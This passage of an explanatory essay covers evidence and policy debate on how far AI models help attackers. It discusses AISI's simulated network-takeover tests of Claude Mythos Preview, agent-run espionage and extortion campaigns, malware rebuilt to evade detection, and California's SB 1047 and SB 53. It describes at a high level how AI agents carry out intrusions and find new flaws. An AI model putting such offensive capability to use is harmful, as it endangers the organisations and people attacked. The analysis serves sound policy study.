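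An attacker also has to string many steps together. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that can be taken over in 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

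AISI tested a newer version in May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to tell how much better the newer version was, but the results show that the tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's test environment as saturated.

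The practice networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and AISI gave it network access at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended organisations by itself, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones was still unknown.

### The November 2025 espionage campaign

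Anthropic had already reported a similar real-world case in November 2025, when it said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

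Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others check its account. They also pointed to the low success rate and the attackers' use of common hacking tools. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The 80–90% figure describes how people and Claude divided the work, which is different from uplift. The group might have broken into the same few organisations without Claude, but more slowly or with more staff.

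The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports a harsher response. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare politicians into rules that would shut out open-source competitors. He later objected to restrictions on Mythos too. When a company has a motive to exaggerate, its claims need outside confirmation, but the motive doesn't show that they are wrong.

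### Lone hackers, criminals and spies

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated. In most of the cases, agents carried out the attack or coordinated it, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

Some of the clearest evidence concerns speed. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, took about three hours to get from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A Russian espionage operation used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild any that the products caught. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise a piece of malware, and this rebuilding threatens to remove much of that time.

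Two cases illustrate the scale of attacks. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, but never got it. In another case, criminals broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

The cases most relevant to depth involve new flaws. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran agents around the clock to search for flaws, and in one month the agents found more than a dozen possible unknown ones in network equipment. A lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and broke into at least four websites with it. The same person separately stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

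The cases look more like capable people doing the work of a team than beginners doing the work of experts. They support a more modest claim than Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The hacktivist ran custom software but may have built it with Claude's help, so their skill is hard to judge.

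Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. But in every case, the attackers used models weaker than Anthropic's Mythos class.

There is some outside support this time. Anthropic published technical traces from several of the operations, and Microsoft had described part of the Russian group's method in July 2026. Earlier reports from other companies were more restrained:

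- Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that state-linked groups were using models for research, translation and coding. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel attacks.
- Google said in January 2025 that hackers using its Gemini model were becoming more productive without gaining new abilities. By November it had found malware that consulted a language model while running, some of it still experimental.
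- OpenAI said in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to their old methods to work faster.

These reports match Anthropic's account of speed. They can't confirm or refute its claim about 2026, because they came before the spread that Anthropic describes and each company mostly sees how its own models are used.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is a better check because it hears from victims. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) covers the NCSC's statement of 24 November, which reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using agents. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel." The agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

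This fits with Anthropic's account if new flaws are the exception and most attackers use agents to find old mistakes, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected system. It also matches the NCSC's forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks up to 2027 by improving existing methods. The NCSC also expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. That expectation looks too optimistic given what the undergraduates and the hacktivist did.

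In early December the agency published the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Models can become much more capable while attackers still rely mostly on old weaknesses, because many attackers use cheaper models and don't need anything better.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

People who expect defenders to win point out that a flaw can only be fixed once someone has found it. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they are now a routine part of securing software. Carlini and colleagues expect models to become routine too, with developers using them to remove flaws before releasing their code. In 2024, Rohlf thought models already helped defenders far more than attackers.

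The opposing argument is mostly that defence takes longer. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, test it and get every user to install it. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's November statement, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. His colleague Ollie Whitehouse, in a post covered by The Record, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws hidden for years.

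Even when developers repair a flaw carefully, attackers can learn enough to exploit it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found an exploit before the fix was public, with only a rough idea of the flaw.

Some figures from the security firm VulnCheck show what is at stake. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. A steady share sounds reassuring, but it applies to a much larger total:

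| Year | Recorded flaws | Exploited, at 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | fewer than 50,000 | fewer than 700 |
| 2026, to mid-November | more than 100,000 | more than 1,400 |

For the number of exploited flaws to stay level, the share exploited would have had to fall to 0.7% or less. The calculation doesn't show that AI caused the extra exploitation. Nor does it show that harm doubled, because a flaw in widely used software that leads to thousands of attacks counts the same as one that affects a single victim. This way of counting may also be why the NCSC's view was calmer. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws.

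Finding more flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them quickly, and so far they can't. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed. Anthropic keeps the details of unfixed flaws private, but an attacker with a similar model could find the same ones.

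How long defenders have to fix flaws depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. Mythos Preview was announced in April, so an open model of similar ability would be expected in October or November, when maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger. It could take somewhat longer, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the trend in building exploits.

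## How companies, governments and legislators decide that uplift is large enough to act on

A company about to release a model, or a legislator voting on a bill, has to decide before anyone knows how much uplift the model gives. Some people want to wait until a study has shown uplift, while others want to act once tests can no longer rule it out. Much of the policy dispute since 2023 has been about which standard to use.

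### Shown, or not ruled out

Whether the Active Site laboratory trial justifies adding safeguards depends on the standard of proof. Its 95% interval for novices with models ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times the chance of success without them. The interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling), so a company or government that requires proof of uplift would do nothing, while one that wants to rule out a doubling would add safeguards.

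The standard also affects who benefits from a weak study. Small trials produce wide confidence intervals, so they probably won't prove uplift or rule it out. A company that wants to release its model therefore has little reason to pay for a large trial if regulators demand proof of uplift, but good reason to do so if they want uplift ruled out.

Decision-makers can reasonably use different standards for different measures. Suppose a filter costs $10 million a year and would prevent an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The filter is worth the money if the yearly chance of that attack is above 1%. If banning the model would cost its users $500 million a year, a ban would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 50%. But if the ban would prevent a pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage, it would be worthwhile at any yearly chance above 0.05%, which is too small for a trial to measure.

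### What SB 1047 counted as harm

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version that came close to the "not ruled out" standard. That version required developers to determine, before training a large model, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability meant an ability to cause certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model, which is a definition of uplift. Developers that could not exclude one could still go ahead, but only with safeguards and only if no unreasonable risk remained.

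The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care. In negligence law, that roughly means weighing the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of preventing it. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and to expensive modifications of them. It defined critical harm as any of the following, if a model caused or "materially enabled" it:

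- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime for a person
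- other grave harms of comparable severity

Most of the data thefts Anthropic has described would fall outside this definition because they did not hit critical infrastructure or cause damage on that scale.

The bill also excluded harm from information that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. This put the "no better than search" argument into the bill. If LeCun was right that a model only repeats what people can find on Google, harm from that information would not have counted. The baseline for comparison included models below the bill's cost limit but not other large models, so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's equally capable large model.

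The exclusion is harder to apply when a model explains a public scientific paper to someone who could not have understood it on their own. It applies, however much the explanation helped, if "accessible" means that the person could have downloaded the paper, but not if it means that they could have understood it. Commenters on *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued for both readings. One thought it made no sense to hold a developer liable for a clear explanation when a popular science YouTuber would not be. Another replied that a chatbot is more like a private tutor, whom the police would certainly question if a pupil built a weapon.

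Even without the exclusion, the developer would have been liable only if a court found that the explanation materially enabled the attack and that the developer had not taken reasonable care. According to the post, whose author had checked the legal terms with a law professor, a model that halved the cost of an attack probably would not count as materially enabling it, while one that cut the cost a hundredfold probably would. The case would also be weaker if the attacker could easily have hired a tutor or used a smaller model. No court ever had to choose between the two readings, but the second seems closer to the bill's purpose, since jargon keeps people from using information about as effectively as restricting access to it does.

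### The campaign and the veto

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that federal law already made it a crime to create biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, so the bill would bring "little marginal benefit." This argument could hold even if models gave a great deal of uplift, because it concerns what the bill would add to existing law. But it is weak for attackers whom the threat of prison doesn't deter, and those attackers matter most for biological weapons. The firm had a stronger objection to making officers certify vague risks under penalty of perjury, a requirement that legislators later removed.

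After the veto, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, set out the "shown" standard in *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024). He wanted new rules only once people understood AI's marginal risk compared with existing computer systems. He pointed out that some people had called GPT-2, a 2019 model, too dangerous to release, and that much stronger models had since done little harm. That record is a fair reason to distrust early alarms, but it is weak evidence about models with abilities that GPT-2 lacked.

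Andrew Ng objected in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024) that a developer cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse its technology. The objection applies better to the early draft than to the final bill, which required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. He also wanted more research into unidentified harms, followed by laws against harmful applications. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), likewise wanted to guard against "demonstrable risks". She argued that there was little sign of mass-casualty harm, citing the paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, which had found that earlier studies did not show an added risk. In a later letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

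Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that if legislators waited for completely clear standards, they would never pass anything. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) similarly argued in a letter to the state's leaders that the risks were probable and serious enough to require testing, even though their nature and timing were uncertain. Bengio wrote in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024) that companies should not "grade their own homework", but he also praised the bill for relying on their self-assessments. The bill addressed that tension by requiring a yearly outside audit from 2026.

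In September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that their statement, which Hinton also signed, warned that the most powerful models might soon expand access to biological weapons. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reports that LeCun replied that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could do in the near term. He said they were inexperienced and overestimated how fast their employers would progress. The supporters' expectations have proved more accurate than his, at least on cyberattacks.

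Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said there was a problem to solve and agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. That concern is reasonable for biological design tools, some of which cost far less than $100 million to train. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

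### How SB 53 moved the decision to companies

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice and signed a successor bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" instead of the vetoed bill's "critical harm."

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Any model that materially enables a mass-casualty weapon | A model that gives expert-level help to create or release one |
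| Cyberattacks | A model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions | A model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks, $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
| Public information | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it elsewhere | Excluded if available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model |
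| Main duty | Take reasonable care | Publish a safety framework and follow it |

SB 53 better handles cases where a model explains a paper. A plain explanation probably does not have a substantially similar form to the paper, and the developer cannot argue that another general-purpose model would have given the same help. The remaining question is whether the explanation amounts to expert-level assistance.

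SB 53 is much narrower on cyberattacks. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so even a far more destructive version might not meet the law's definition. The law also leaves the standard of proof to developers. The largest developers must set and publish their own capability thresholds and report the results of their assessments.

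### How the three largest companies judged their models

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. According to Fox News, he said models could already fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them in two to three years.

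In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters on dangerous biology questions and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's threshold for these protections was that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it applied the protections without having determined that the model crossed the threshold.

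Part of its evidence was a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, the ratio was 1.70. Each group had only about ten people, and the margins for the internet and Opus 4 groups were both plus or minus 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the Opus 4 ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The trial is decent evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it didn't measure how much the model would help them carry one out.

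When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It therefore could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models had arrived by the time they finished. In the same revision, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It had stronger evidence when it restricted Mythos Preview that April, because the model had already produced working exploits.

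OpenAI's approach has been similar. After reporting "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4 in early 2024, it adopted a threshold called High capability, for models that give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases from one model to the next still count towards the threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. It made a similar precautionary decision on cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The simulated laboratory work in its GPT-6.2 tests is closer to a completed task than the written answers of 2024 were, but it measures what the model can do alone and doesn't compare people with and without the model.

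Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", with an alert threshold below each one to give early warning. In November 2025 it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for either weapons or cyberattacks, though it had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. On weapons, the company found the model's information accurate and occasionally actionable, but generally not complete or detailed enough to help attackers significantly. DeepMind's decision gave more weight to demonstrated ability than Anthropic's and OpenAI's did, although the alert threshold leaves some room for error.

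Critics have accused companies of both understating and overstating the danger. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that their reports mostly failed to support their conclusions because they did not explain which results would have counted as dangerous. He also thought the companies often tested their models in ways that understated the models' abilities. LeCun suspects that companies exaggerate danger to win rules that hurt their competitors. Both motives are plausible, because a low estimate helps a company release a model without costly safeguards, while a high one helps it advertise the model's power or restrict open rivals. Publishing the test design and passing score in advance would help guard against both kinds of bias.

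### What outside judges concluded

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In results published in July 2025, the median specialist put the risk at 0.3% without a major advance in AI, and at 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That second estimate fell to about 0.4% with controls on access to models and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

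Most of the specialists had not expected a model to do this well on the test before 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The specialists were estimating a risk that nobody can measure, and they may have treated the test as a sign of much broader progress, so we can't conclude that o3 raised the risk fivefold. But their answers do show that they considered this kind of practical advice important before they knew that models could give it.

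Bengio's panel changed its assessment over the same period, between its reports of May 2024 and February 2026. Newsom's expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), also changed its view, deciding between its March 2025 draft and its final version in June that the evidence of weapons risk had grown. In *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, Jackson (2025) reports that the group cited "capability jumps" described by developers. Both panels therefore relied partly on the companies' own tests, so their agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI is less independent than it appears.

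The US government has moved from monitoring to intervention. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open-weight models and recommended watching for signs of risk, advice that Lofgren cited in opposing SB 1047. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national-security risks in cyberattacks and weapons development, and assigned a federal centre to test for them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Export controls let the department act on national-security grounds without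 publishing an estimate of uplift, so outsiders can't easily tell what standard of proof it applied.

### Who changed their minds

In biology, tests of practical troubleshooting changed opinion the most. Sceptics in 2023 and early 2024 could argue that models repeated textbooks, but that became much harder once models outscored virologists on questions about failed experiments. The laboratory trials have not had the same effect, because the best of them found no clear benefit. In cybersecurity, working exploits and completed attacks on practice networks did more to persuade people, including Kapoor and Narayanan.

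LeCun remains unpersuaded, apart from his small concession on coding and mathematics. In *A victory for innovation and open source*, Ng welcomed the veto and called for rules based on "science, not science-fiction." Ng's case against regulating the technology never depended on low uplift, so a better trial would not necessarily change his mind. Casado based his case on the evidence about marginal risk, and there is now much more of that evidence for cyberattacks than when he wrote.
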